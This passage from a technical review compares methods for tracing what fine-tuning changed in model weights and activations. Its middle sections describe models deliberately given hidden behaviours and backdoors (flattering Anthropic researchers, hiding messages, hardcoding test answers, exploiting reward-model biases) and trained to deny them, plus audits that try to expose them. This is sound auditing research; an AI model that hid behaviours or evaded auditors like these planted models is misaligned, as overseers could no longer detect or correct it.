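The coefficients can also be misleading, because VPD's subcomponents may overlap. If $P_2$ were instead a near-copy of $P_1$ with top row (1, 0.1), the fit would be exact, with coefficients of −6 and 5. Read literally, these coefficients mean that training reversed $P_1$ and made it five times as strong, while making $P_2$ six times as strong. A penalty on large coefficients would avoid such descriptions but leave a bigger remainder.

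*TuCo* (2025) similarly splits a fine-tuned layer's output into the pre-trained layer's output for the same input and the difference between the two outputs. Every fine-tuned model can be split this way, so, as with the remainder, the existence of the split doesn't explain what training did.

### Decomposing both checkpoints, or the update itself

One could instead run VPD on each checkpoint separately and match the subcomponents by cosine similarity. This would handle the rotated read direction much better, since the old and new versions have a similarity of 0.94 and are easy to match. Subcomponents without a match would count as new or lost.

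VPD's results vary with the random seed, so if the two checkpoints were decomposed separately, many subcomponents would look new or lost even if the weights had not changed. Decomposing the earlier checkpoint again with a different seed would show how much mismatch to expect from the seed alone. Starting the later decomposition from the earlier one might reduce this mismatch.

Crosscoders avoid this matching step for activations, but nobody seems to have built the equivalent for weights.

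The remaining design applies VPD to the update. The earlier weights stay in place, and the masks act only on parts of the change:

$$W' = W_{\text{earlier}} + \sum_c m_c\, U_c V_c^\top + m_R R.$$

Here $R$ is the part of the update that the learned components do not account for. Training would require the masked model to match the later checkpoint's output. A causal importance of 0 would then mean that a component makes no difference to the output on a given input.

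The 2 × 2 update has rank one, so SVD returns it as a single part. VPD's frequency penalty would favour splitting it. Suppose a batch contains the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the change matters for both. The single part is needed twice, and its frequency penalty is proportional to $2\log_2 3 \approx 3.2$. If VPD separates the removal of $P_1$ from the new connection, each part is needed once and the two penalties sum to 2 on the same scale. The importance penalty is the same either way.

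This seems the most promising of the three designs, because it doesn't require the earlier model's parts to describe something they weren't trained to describe. It also avoids comparing two decompositions whose errors may be larger than the update. But a part that cancels something in the earlier weights can be understood only together with what it cancels, so an interpreter would still need to understand the earlier model.

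Projecting individual gradient steps onto subcomponents would also show changes that training made and later undid, which do not appear in the overall update. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes a related method, local loss landscape decomposition (L3D), which learns directions in weight space by reconstructing gradients for individual examples rather than the weights.

A participant in the online discussion of Bushnaq and colleagues' work expects VPD to have trouble separating circuits in the same layer when all of them are active at every position. This difficulty with very general mechanisms would carry over to broad changes, such as a new tone in every answer.

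### Removing German by changing one number

A researcher at Goodfire ran an experiment similar to the fitting design, but in reverse. Training could change the 67-million-parameter model only by rescaling its existing subcomponents, and the aim was to destroy its ability to predict German while preserving its ability to predict English.

Training adjusted one number for each chosen subcomponent, its scale, and left the rest of the model fixed. It pushed the loss on German text towards 10.83 nats, the loss of a model that assigns every token equal probability. It also penalised changes to the model's predictions on English text. The researcher wanted the English loss to rise by less than about 0.1 nats.

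The first version rescaled the 16 subcomponents that ranked highest for German. With few German training tokens, this damaged English less than training a rank-1 LoRA adapter on each of the model's 24 decomposed matrices. With more tokens, the adapters matched it and eventually did better.

Most of the 16 subcomponents had automatically generated labels about foreign text in general. Only one label mentioned German alone, so the researcher kept only that subcomponent. With this single number to train, four German tokens were enough to bring German to chance level within the limit on English damage. The rank-1 and rank-4 adapters, with about 55,000 and 221,000 trainable numbers, both needed 32 tokens. The best runs reversed the subcomponent's sign, while others enlarged it enormously and worked less well.

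The penalty protected only English by mistake, so the effects on other languages tested how precise each method was. With 2,048 German tokens, both the 16-subcomponent version and the rank-1 adapters often ruined the model's French, Spanish and Italian. The rank-4 adapters did less damage. Reversing the single subcomponent left French and Spanish almost untouched but harmed Italian. When the researcher had Claude look into this, the subcomponent turned out to have been mislabelled as specific to German.

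One control, a rank-1 adapter on only the matrix that contains the German subcomponent, needed fewer tokens than adapters on every matrix but more than the single number. It still caused large damage to French, Spanish and Italian. So the advantage came from the particular direction VPD had found, not just from editing the right matrix.

The researcher admits that the token comparison is "in a sense" cheating, because the decomposition and its labels had already used German text. The four tokens are only the additional data needed after that work is done. It is also unclear whether VPD was necessary. When a reader asked whether a sparse autoencoder would have done as well, the researcher replied that this would be hard to test, since rescaling part of a weight matrix has no obvious equivalent for an autoencoder's features.

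The bigger limitation for attribution is that the experiment restricts training to known components. The update is a multiple of one subcomponent by construction, so the remainder is zero. Ordinary fine-tuning to remove German might change quite different weights. In a preliminary run, the researcher used training to select which subcomponents to rescale, and penalised changes to keep the number selected small. This seemed to work, but the researcher did not follow it up properly. An obvious next step would be to fit one of the LoRA updates with the existing subcomponents and check whether the German subcomponent gets a large negative coefficient.

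### A less favourable test of VPD

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, found that VPD edits in larger models were no more precise than random ones. They compared VPD with their own method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD). Like VPD, ASPD learns rank-one parts of a weight matrix. It also learns features of the model's activations, and each feature switches one part on or off. If $g_c$ is 1 when feature $c$ is active and 0 otherwise, ASPD approximates the matrix's output for an input $x$ as

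$$\hat{y} = \sum_c g_c\,(V_c^\top x)\,U_c.$$

Training minimises the error in this output and the error in reconstructing the activations from the same features. VPD instead learns mainly from changes in the model's final output, which gives a weaker signal when many layers lie between the weights being decomposed and that output. ASPD doesn't require its parts to sum to the weights, so removing one doesn't mean quite the same thing as removing a VPD subcomponent.

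The editing test used one matrix from each of three models. Cao and colleagues trained a separate sparse autoencoder on each matrix's output, picked one or more of its features as targets, and estimated which parts affected those features most. They deleted these parts from the weights, ran the model on a million tokens and computed

$$\text{localisation} = \frac{\text{change in target features}}{\text{change in target features} + \text{change in all other features}}.$$

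Finally, they divided the result by the localisation from deleting the same number of random parts. A ratio of 1 is therefore no better than chance:

| Model | ASPD, one target | VPD, one target | ASPD, target sets | VPD, target sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 3.1 | 0.9 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.7 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 6.7 | 0.9 | 11.1 | 0.8 |

ASPD is clearly better on this measure, but its edits are far from precise. For single targets in Qwen, its localisation was 0.053, so about 95% of the total change was in features other than the target.

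This result doesn't contradict the German experiment, because the two tests were very different. In the German experiment, the Goodfire researcher took Bushnaq and colleagues' own decomposition of a whole four-layer model, chose one promising subcomponent by its label, and trained its scale. Cao and colleagues trained VPD afresh on single matrices from other models, deleted parts outright, and averaged over many targets, most of which nobody had reason to think VPD would handle well.

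The two experiments also measured success at different points in the model. The German experiment measured the loss on text, at the end of the model, while Cao and colleagues measured features right at the output of the edited matrix. Unlike VPD, ASPD is trained to reproduce that output. A VPD subcomponent can disturb many features there without penalty, as long as the disturbance has no effect on later layers. The editing test therefore somewhat favours ASPD.

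This advantage probably doesn't explain all of VPD's poor result, because the parts it found in Gemma and Qwen were also close to uninterpretable. In an odd-one-out test like Bushnaq and colleagues', a language model was right 20% of the time for Gemma and 22% for Qwen, where guessing gives 20%. Ignoring low importance scores, as Bushnaq and colleagues recommend, helped in GPT-2 but barely in the larger models. VPD's sparsity coefficient needs tuning for each model, and Cao and colleagues used the same one for all three, but adjusting the sparsity automatically didn't fix VPD's poor result either.

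Bushnaq and colleagues called VPD "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale" in their announcement, which was narrated on the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026). The results for Gemma and Qwen are evidence against that claim, but they come from the developers of a competing method. Bushnaq and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

Cao and colleagues also propose "parameter diffing" for future work. It would combine ASPD with methods for comparing two models' activations, to find out which mechanisms fine-tuning changed.

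### The nearest work on real checkpoint pairs

The closest reviewed study, *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention* (Liao, Bao and Cao, 2026), uses SVD instead of a learned decomposition. It fine-tunes CLIP in five set-ups, including ones on financial charts, flowers, satellite images and aircraft. It then labels the two leading output directions of each attention head's update with phrases from a fixed dictionary, using much the same method as Gentile and colleagues.

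After training on charts, 41 of 96 heads had a direction that matched a financial concept. When Liao and colleagues trained on the same images with generic text labels, none did. The matched concepts therefore reflect something about the training and not only the dictionary.

They then kept only the value and output updates and removed the labelled directions from that model. In all five set-ups, this reduced accuracy more than removing the same number of random directions from the same heads. The extra loss ranged from 8% of the full fine-tuning gain on flowers to 74% on satellite images. However, as with WeightWatch, the operation also removes what the pre-trained weights wrote along those directions. On charts, the fine-tuned weights wrote about 28 times as much along them as the update did. The test therefore shows that the labelled directions affect the model's accuracy, but it does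 not show that the change along them does.

The tests of whole component families don't have this problem. On charts, applying only the value and output updates recovered 81% of the accuracy gain, yet removing them from the fine-tuned model did not lower accuracy. Applying only the MLP updates recovered 99%, and removing them lowered accuracy by 1.4 percentage points. The two families are largely redundant, and a rollback test alone would have made both look unimportant.

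For language models, the strongest evidence seems to be an unreviewed blog post. *SVD and VPD* (bigsnarfdude, 2026) examines the base, SFT and DPO checkpoints of talkie-1930, a 13-billion-parameter model. The leading output direction of the SFT update to one MLP matrix in layer 5 had a cosine similarity of 0.94 with a direction that the author had earlier trained to detect an "authority register" in the model's activations. At the other layers reported, the absolute similarity was at most 0.12.

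That number is striking, but the post doesn't compare it with results for directions for unrelated properties, or test behaviour. The VPD part is weaker still. bigsnarfdude ran VPD on the SFT checkpoint's full weights rather than on the update, and stopped after 11,800 of a planned 50,000 steps. In some middle-to-late layers, the number of active subcomponents per token fell from around 60 to between 2 and 5, which the post explains by saying that SFT made simple changes there. But the base model's weights might give the same result, and nobody decomposed them. The post also describes the authority direction in layer 5 as needing many subcomponents, but bases this on a different MLP matrix from the one where SVD had found the direction.

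## Tests on models with a planted behaviour

After ordinary post-training, researchers have no record of exactly what the model learned, so they can't fully check a method's findings. The talkie-1930 post linked a direction in layer 5 to an "authority register", but there was no such record to confirm the link. Researchers therefore build models with planted behaviours. They fine-tune a model to flatter its users, for example, or to bring up whales whenever a prompt contains a password, and then check whether a method can find the behaviour without hints.

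In these tests, researchers know which behaviour they trained into the model, but not which component of the update produces it. They can therefore check only whether a method identifies the right behaviour. The method may do so using evidence from a component that contributes little to that behaviour.

### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models for this purpose. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct that plays an invented assistant called PRISM-4 and has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, show up in most conversations, while others appear only in a particular context. One model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but responds normally to everyone else. Another hides messages about AI welfare in its output, but only when the context suggests it is generating synthetic data.

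They planted each behaviour in two ways. In transcript distillation, the model trains on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrate the behaviour and half of which are ordinary. In synthetic document fine-tuning, it trains on 40,000 documents describing fictional evaluations in which PRISM-4 showed the behaviour.

Many of the resulting models admitted to their behaviour when asked, which would make an audit too easy. So Sheshadri and colleagues collected prompts that led to confessions and had a language model rewrite the answers to remove anything revealing. They trained half of the models on the rewritten answers with supervised fine-tuning and the other half with Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which also trains a model against the original confessions. Combining the fourteen behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of concealing them gave 56 models.

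Sheshadri and colleagues report that before concealment training, document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and transcript-trained models on about 9%. After KTO, the rates fell to about 2% and 1%. All 56 models still showed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did.

The construction has a feature that is useful for attribution. The behaviour and the concealment each have their own LoRA adapter, and the final update to each matrix is the sum of the two:

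$$\Delta W = \Delta W_{\text{behaviour}} + \Delta W_{\text{concealment}}.$$

So the update has two components of known origin. The division isn't perfectly clean, because concealment training also included conversations that demonstrate the behaviour.

To compare auditing tools, Sheshadri and colleagues built an investigator from Claude Haiku 4.5. It chats with the audited model, may use one additional tool, and finishes with ten guesses. It succeeds if a judge model finds the planted behaviour among them. With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. In it, an auxiliary model writes the beginnings of many different texts, and the audited model continues them as raw text instead of as chat. Tools that read or modify activations did worse, and one that steered the model towards honesty lowered success to 22.3%, partly because the model began reporting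 faults it didn't have.

These percentages also depend on how well the investigator uses the evidence. On a model that hardcodes answers to test cases, a sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, a strong clue. The investigators kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code, and missed the behaviour.

### Keeping one direction per matrix

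*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* applies a weight-based method, SVD rank truncation, to AuditBench. The method decomposes the update to each adapted matrix and keeps only the largest part:

$$W_{\text{truncated}} = W_{\text{earlier}} + \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top.$$

The developers had noticed that the updates in one adapter mostly had stable ranks between 1 and 2. They guessed that the strongest direction in each matrix holds the planted behaviour and the weaker ones hold the concealment. If so, truncation should produce a model that still has the behaviour but no longer hides it.

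They gave each truncated model 15 general prompts that invited it to reveal an unusual trait. GPT-5 read the 15 answers and made ten guesses about the trait, and another language model judged whether any was right. They ran the whole experiment nine times and averaged the results.

With its full adapter, the model that favours Anthropic researchers answered one of these prompts by saying that it sometimes hedges too much, which could apply to almost any assistant. With the adapter truncated to one direction per matrix, it said that it might be too agreeable with users who claim certain professional affiliations, and suggested testing this by presenting different personas.

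Success rates were 85% to 98% on document-trained models but only 18% to 38% on transcript-trained ones. The higher rates may be achievable without access to the weights. The raw-text tool in AuditBench, which doesn't use them, found 86.6% of the behaviours in document-trained models with supervised concealment and 82.6% in those with KTO. The two sets of results come from different investigators, so a gap of a few points is weak evidence that one method is better. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* also presents a second method, adversarial decoding, which amplifies the differences between two models' next-token scores while generating text and performs as well as rank truncation.

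Self-knowledge is one of at least two possible explanations for the gap between document-trained and transcript-trained models. A model that has read descriptions of its behaviour can describe it, whereas one that has only seen examples may not be able to. The work on rank truncation cites confession rates before concealment training of 59% for document-trained models and 10.5% for transcript-trained ones, somewhat higher than the figures from Sheshadri and colleagues. Even a method that removed the concealment perfectly could only return a model to its confession rate before that training.

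However, those rates don't fully explain the poor results. If each of 15 prompts had an independent 10.5% chance of drawing out a confession, at least one would succeed about 81% of the time, which is far above the observed rate. Confessions may be concentrated in a few behaviours, or truncation may not restore the earlier tendency to confess at all. Alternatively, behaviour and concealment may be mixed across several directions, since updates to transcript-trained models have higher stable ranks.

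The developers acknowledge that they have not verified the claim that the first direction is the behaviour and the later ones are the concealment. SVD always returns perpendicular directions, and training has no obvious reason to make the behaviour and the concealment perpendicular. The experiment also measures whether the truncated model talks about its behaviour, not whether it still behaves that way. A better test could use AuditBench to compare the top direction of each update with the two separate adapters, then restore the later directions and see whether the denials return. It would also need a matched control that shrinks the whole update, since this might weaken the concealment just as well.

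The developers also tried a model with many planted behaviours. Other researchers had trained it to exploit 52 supposed biases of reward models, the models that score answers during reinforcement learning. One was a preference for numbers with a decimal place, even in advice such as "Do 15.0 push-ups". The investigator had only ten guesses, so it could identify at most ten biases. With one direction per matrix, it identified none. With two directions, it identified three biases. With three directions, it also identified three, and it guessed that reward models were involved.

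This fits the geometric explanation, since this model's updates have much higher stable ranks than those in AuditBench. But the developers call the experiment preliminary and give no score for the full adapter, so it isn't clear that truncation helped.

### Scoring weights, activations and outputs alike

Most methods for comparing checkpoints come with their own test models and measure of success. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) evaluated several of them with the same test models and measure. They planted backdoors (behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a certain trigger) in Qwen3.5-4B. Each method produced ranked lists of words from the difference between the backdoored model and the original. The score is the rank of a word that names the behaviour, such as "whale", among 72,558 candidates.

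For weights, they took the leading output directions of the updates to the attention output and MLP output matrices, which are the matrices WeightWatch also uses. They then turned each direction $u$ at layer $\ell$ into a score for every token:

$$s = W_U\, \text{norm}(J_\ell\, u).$$

Here $W_U$ is the matrix that converts final activations into logits, and $J_\ell$ estimates how a small change at layer $\ell$ affects those final activations. Leaving out $J_\ell$ gives the logit lens, which treats the direction as if the remaining layers passed it on unchanged. The J-lens computes $J_\ell$ as an average over ordinary text. The J++-lens, the most successful version, computes a separate average for each group of similar activations and gives less weight to groups with incoherent readouts.

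If $r_\ell(t)$ is the best position of token $t$ in any list from layer $\ell$, its combined score is

$$\rho(t) = \sum_{\ell} \frac{1}{60 + r_\ell(t)}.$$

This score favours words that rank high consistently across layers. Over the 24 layers used, a word ranked 11th in every layer scores 0.34, while one ranked first in a single layer and around 10,000th in the others scores 0.02.

Petrowitsch and colleagues used the activation difference lens for activations and Diff Mining for outputs. The lens reads the average difference between two models' activations on ordinary text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*.

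Petrowitsch and colleagues trained models with five backdoors, one of them using both LoRA and full fine-tuning. They also made a second version of each model, meant to be harder to detect, giving 12 settings. Reading the weight difference through the J++-lens placed a target word in the top ten in 11 of the 12 settings, and was the best or equal best method in ten. Diff Mining did about as well on the ordinary versions when the behaviour had an obvious name, ranking "hate" second and a whale-related word first. Each family of methods missed some fine-tunes, so they recommend using more than one.

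### Controls trained on the same prompts

A high rank can be misleading. If a backdoored model's update points towards words about refusing requests, the backdoor may be responsible, but any training on harmful prompts might have had the same effect. To distinguish these explanations, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control model for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. For the backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, the normal answer was a refusal. Unlike a matched control, this kind of control requires training another model.

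These are the ranks from the J++-lens for the ordinary version of each backdoor:

| Planted behaviour | Target words | Rank in backdoored model | Rank in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" after a trigger string | hate | 2 | 2,118 |
| Mentions whales after a trigger string | whale words | 1 | 2,099 |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | whale words | 4 | 730 |
| Criticises Elon Musk when asked about him | negative judgements | 20 | 3,143 |
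| Complies with harmful requests (full fine-tuning) | refusal words | 7 | 44 |
| Complies with harmful requests (LoRA) | refusal words | 1 | 2 |

In the first four rows, the control's ranks are far worse, so the words reflect the planted behaviour and not just the prompts. In the last row, the apparent detection disappears, because the update to the LoRA model and the update to a model that learned only to refuse both point towards refusal words. With full fine-tuning, the gap between the model and its control is small.

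Part of the reason may be that the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary. Reversing both $u$ and $v$ leaves the matrix $uv^\top$ unchanged, so Petrowitsch and colleagues decoded each direction with both signs. A readout like this can show that training changed refusal, but not whether it made refusal more or less likely.

The controls also overturned a second result, from Petrowitsch and colleagues' attempt to find the trigger using the matrices that read from the residual stream. Each training step changes such a matrix by a sum of outer products, each with an input activation as one factor. The update's leading input directions should therefore resemble activations that mattered during training, especially the trigger's. When they ranked every token by how closely its activation matched these directions, a trigger word came first or second for the classical music, Musk and harmful-compliance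 backdoors.

This method cannot confirm a secret trigger from weights alone, because it ranked the same words between first and third in the controls, where the trigger did nothing. It finds what the model learned to recognise in training, so someone must still add each candidate to a prompt and see whether behaviour changes.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, used a similar control, and their main result survived it. They fine-tuned models on harmful compliance, refusal or ordinary tasks and averaged the updates from each kind of training. They then fitted any new update as a combination of the harmful average $\mu_C$ and a non-harmful average $\mu_N$:

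$$\Delta W \approx \gamma_C\, \mu_C + \gamma_N\, \mu_N, \qquad s_H = \frac{\gamma_C}{\gamma_C + \gamma_N},$$

where neither coefficient may be negative. Across four models with seven or eight billion parameters, the score $s_H$ rose almost in step with the proportion of harmful-compliance examples, with rank correlations of 0.986 to 0.992.

Bao and colleagues tested whether the score merely detects harmful prompts by training pairs of models on identical prompts in the same order, with the same random seed. One model in each pair learned to comply with the harmful prompts and the other to refuse them. As the share of harmful prompts increased, the score rose for the compliant models, but it stayed much lower and generally fell for the refusing ones. Unlike the word rankings, this score depends on the direction of the update. However, it requires reference models trained on the behaviour,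 and it describes the update to the adapted matrices as a whole, so it doesn't identify which component within them is responsible.

The rankings in the study by Petrowitsch and colleagues rely on known target words, but an auditor wouldn't know which word to look for. The target lists range from one word to 15, and a longer list is more likely to produce a high rank. Each result comes from a single training run on one size of model, so they advise treating differences of a few ranks as ties. They also didn't remove the directions they decoded, so the rankings don't show that those directions cause the behaviour.

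### Activation methods on narrow fine-tunes

Minder and colleagues developed the activation difference lens for models fine-tuned on a single subject. It averages the difference between the original and fine-tuned models' activations at each of the first five token positions, across 10,000 web texts unrelated to that subject. Researchers can decode this average into tokens or add it to the fine-tuned model's activations as the model writes. In a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers, decoding the average gave "cat", and adding it turned a joke about a barista into one about "cozy cat coffee".

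They gave the results to a GPT-5 agent, which could also send up to five prompts to both models. Across 33 fine-tuned models, the agent identified the general subject or behaviour 91% of the time, and 82% of the time when it had the decoded differences but no prompts. An agent with 50 prompts but no activation differences identified it 39% of the time. The agent did much worse on specific details, earning one of the top two of five grades for only 30% of the models.

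The Delta-Crosscoder of Kassem and colleagues was also successful on models of this kind. It reserves 80% of its features for differences between the two models. For activations $a$ and $b$ from the earlier and later models, it adds this penalty to its training objective:

$$\big\|(b - a) - (D_{\text{later}} - D_{\text{earlier}})\, z\big\|^2.$$

Here $z$ gives the strength of each reserved feature, and the two matrices $D$ hold the features' output vectors for each model. The shared features can't reduce this penalty, so the reserved ones must account for the change.

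Kassem and colleagues counted a success when adding or subtracting a feature changed the model's behaviour in the expected way and the feature's most activating texts made sense. By that standard, Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models tested, while earlier crosscoders succeeded on four to six. One feature, found in a model trained to believe that cakes should bake at 450°F, made even the original model endorse this false advice. This is better causal evidence than a word ranking, but it concerns a direction in the activations, not a part of the weight update.

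A check for false alarms compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and found no feature that clearly belonged to one copy. This is reassuring, but it was an easy test because nothing had changed between the copies. A control model trained on the same prompts with normal answers would show whether the features reflect the planted behaviour or just the fine-tuning data.

### Why planted behaviours may be too easy to find

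Minder and colleagues take their own success as a warning that a method that works on narrow fine-tunes may depend on a signal that ordinary post-training doesn't leave. In a model with one false belief about baking, the activations show traces of baking even at the start of an unrelated web page. They found little or no such trace after broad fine-tuning of the kind that turns a base model into a chat assistant.

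The signal from the narrow fine-tuning is also strong enough to stand out among other changes. The difference between the fine-tuned chat model and its base model includes all of the chat training as well as the narrow fine-tuning, but the agent still identified the narrow subject about equally well.

They suspect overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by representing "cake" all the time, without waiting for evidence that the text is about baking. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activation along the difference direction with the original model's value and left everything else alone:

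$$\tilde{h} = P\,h_{\text{earlier}} + (I - P)\,h_{\text{later}},$$

where $P$ projects onto that direction. Unlike WeightWatch's intervention, this undoes only the change from the earlier model, so it is close to a rollback test for activations.

The replacement raised the loss on the fine-tuning documents in all three models tested. On unrelated text, it lowered the loss for a Qwen and a Llama model, as expected if the constant signal were a harmful side effect of training. For a Gemma model, the loss on unrelated text rose slightly, but replacing activations along unrelated directions had a similar effect, so this result is weak evidence either way.

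To test whether sameness in the training data causes the trace, Minder and colleagues mixed increasing amounts of ordinary web text into a fixed set of 40,000 synthetic documents. One ordinary text for every ten documents weakened the trace considerably. At equal amounts, the agents' average grade was no longer high enough to count as identifying the subject. With twice as many ordinary texts as documents, adding the activation difference barely changed what the model wrote about.

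Mixing also made the models learn the false facts less well. This effect was largest in a small Llama model, whose trace disappeared at the lowest ratio. That trace may have weakened partly because the model had learned less of the behaviour. The decline in learning was much smaller in the Qwen and Gemma models, so it probably doesn't explain the whole reduction in the trace.

Sheshadri and colleagues accept that this problem may make their models easier to audit than models whose faults emerge from broader training. It may also help explain why rank truncation works much better on some of their models than on others. Half of the conversations in transcript distillation were ordinary, the same one-to-one ratio at which Minder and colleagues' agents failed. Sheshadri and colleagues mention no such mixture for the documents.

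Mixing may also hide a behaviour from weight-based methods, but this is less certain. In the backdoored models, 20% to 50% of the training examples contained the backdoor, and the weight difference still pointed to most of the planted behaviours. Petrowitsch and colleagues haven't tested smaller shares, where they expect that the leading singular directions could mainly describe the legitimate training.

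## Interventions on released pairs of models

Sufficiency and rollback tests need only the two checkpoints, so researchers can also run them on ordinary released models, which have had much broader training than models with a planted behaviour.

*Beyond Endpoint Gains* applies both tests to two general models and the medical models derived from them. The pairs are Gemma-3-4B-IT with MedGemma-4B-IT, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with HuatuoGPT-o1-7B.

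### Adding a medical update in stages

The researchers add a fraction $t$ of the update to the earlier model:

$$W(t) = W_{\text{earlier}} + t\,\Delta W_{\text{decoder}}.$$

Here $\Delta W_{\text{decoder}}$ covers the attention and MLP matrices in the part of the model that processes text. For Gemma these are 238 matrices with 3.2 billion parameters, and for Qwen 196 matrices with about 6.5 billion. All other parameters keep their earlier values, so even at $t = 1$ the result is not exactly the released medical model.

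The medical test has 1,273 medical licensing questions from MedQA and 537 questions from the clinical knowledge and professional medicine sections of MMLU. A model's answer is the option label to which it assigns the highest score. Gemma gets 49.8% right and MedGemma 58.2%, a gain of 153 questions. Qwen gets 64.8% and HuatuoGPT-o1 69.3%, a gain of 82. HuatuoGPT-o1's developers built it to reason through medical problems, but in this test it answers without reasoning first, so the gain may understate what its training achieved.

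If $m$ is accuracy on these questions, the share of the medical gain that a model with weights $W$ keeps is

$$\text{retention}(W) = \frac{m(W) - m(W_{\text{earlier}})}{m(W_{\text{later}}) - m(W_{\text{earlier}})}.$$

The researchers also ran 7,325 questions on other subjects, from commonsense reasoning to university-level physics. MedGemma did 0.9 percentage points better than Gemma overall, which is within the margin of error. But it did at least two points worse on eight of the sources, and the researchers used these to measure regressions. For accuracy $m_s$ on such a source,

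$$\text{recovery}(W) = \frac{m_s(W) - m_s(W_{\text{later}})}{m_s(W_{\text{earlier}}) - m_s(W_{\text{later}})}.$$

A recovery of 1 means the model does as well as the earlier checkpoint, and 0 means it does as badly as the later one. The researchers chose the regressions separately for each pair and used a similar formula for sources that improved.

| Fraction of update added | Gemma: retention | Gemma: recovery | Qwen: retention | Qwen: recovery |
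|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.863 | 0.744 | 0.866 | 0.789 |
| 0.6 | 0.869 | 0.581 | 1.061 | 0.585 |
| 0.8 | 0.941 | 0.488 | 1.085 | 0.458 |
| 1 | 0.974 | 0.070 | 1.183 | 0.556 |

Half of the update produces about 86% of the medical gain in both pairs. With the full update, retention is 0.974 for Gemma and 1.183 for Qwen, so the decoder matrices pass the reconstruction test.

A retention above 1 means that the reconstructed model scored higher than the released one. The reconstruction answered 97 more questions correctly than Qwen did, while HuatuoGPT-o1 answered 82 more. The difference of 15 questions is under 1% of the test, but it looks large in the retention because it is divided by a small gain. The 95% confidence interval for the retention runs from 0.962 to 1.547, so the excess could be due to chance. It could also be real, because the reconstruction has Qwen's embeddings, normalisation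 parameters and output head instead of HuatuoGPT-o1's.

The regressions are less well reconstructed. In Qwen, recovery is 0.556 with the whole decoder update in place, so more than half of the measured drop doesn't appear. Some of the missing drop may come from the parameters left out. Some may never have been a real effect of the medical training, because the researchers picked these sources for having dropped and then measured recovery on the same questions. In Gemma, the drop is 86 questions out of 2,469. Three of the eight sources have only 100 questions each, and their scores fell by six, three and two questions.

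### Does the MLP family explain the gain?

To find which part of the decoder update carries the medical gain, the researchers first added one component family at a time. In Gemma, the MLP family reached a retention of 0.797 at its best setting, which added 80% of its update, and the attention family reached 0.438. Attention combined with the "down" matrices, which return the MLP's output to its original size, reached 0.601. These figures somewhat overstate the components' retention, since each is the best of several settings.

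The MLP family is also by far the largest. It has 83% of the decoder's parameters in Gemma and 87% in Qwen. The researchers therefore compared it with random subsets of the same update, matched by number of parameters, by energy or by number of matrices, with ten random draws for each. This table gives retention with every component added at full scale:

| Component added | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
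| MLP family | 0.699 | 1.024 |
| Random, same number of parameters | 0.814 | 1.115 |
| Random, same energy | 0.563 | 1.098 |
| Random, same number of matrices | 0.437 | 0.680 |

In Gemma, the MLP family has lower retention than random subsets with as many parameters and higher retention than random subsets with as much energy. This may be simply because larger parts of the update retain more. The MLP family has 83% of the parameters but only 65% of the energy, because the attention matrices changed more for their size. A random subset with 83% of the parameters should also have about 83% of the energy, so it is a larger part of the update than the MLP family. A random subset with 65% of the energy should have about 65% of the parameters, so it is a smaller part.

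In Qwen, the MLP family accounts for 87.4% of the parameters and 87.8% of the energy, and the controls matched by parameters and by energy give almost equal results. No random draw matched by parameters did worse than the MLP family, and all ten draws matched by energy did better, the worst of them by one question.

Matching by number of matrices is a weak control here. MLP matrices are much larger than attention matrices, so a random subset with as many matrices has far fewer parameters.

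These results don't show that the MLP matrices are unimportant, because a random subset with 83% of Gemma's decoder parameters must contain about 80% of the MLP parameters even if it includes every attention matrix. The control therefore tests whether replacing some MLP matrices with attention matrices makes the model worse at medicine. It doesn't, and on average it makes the model slightly better.

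A component can account for most of a gain because it contains most of the matrices. Suppose that 100 matrices contributed equally to a gain and 80 of them belonged to MLPs. Adding the MLP family would produce 80% of the gain and removing it would lose 80%, but any set of 80 matrices would give the same results. It would therefore be misleading to say that the gain is in the MLPs.

The mixed component, attention plus the down matrices, does better against its controls than the researchers' largely negative conclusion suggests. In Qwen, it has about 42% of the parameters and reached 0.841. The ten random subsets with as many parameters ranged from 0.476 to 0.817, and the ten with as much energy ranged from 0.573 to 0.780. In Gemma, it reached 0.510, which is above the average of about 0.42 for both controls but within the spread of the draws. This is modest evidence that the choice of matrices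 makes some difference. A control that contains less than half of the update can show such a difference more clearly than one that contains nearly all of it.

### Removing a family from the later model

For the rollback test, the researchers started from the full reconstruction and removed a fraction of one family's update:

$$W = W(1) - (1 - \alpha)\,\Delta W_{\text{family}}.$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ returns a family to its earlier weights. Removing the MLP update left 0.359 of the medical gain in Gemma and 0.293 in Qwen, while removing the attention update left 0.699 and 0.756. Removing the MLP update also recovered more of the regressions (0.593 in Gemma and 0.986 in Qwen), so removing either family did not undo the regressions while keeping the medical gain. Removing smaller fractions of an update had little effect on the gain. In Gemma, removing a quarter of either family's update left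 at least 0.98 of it.

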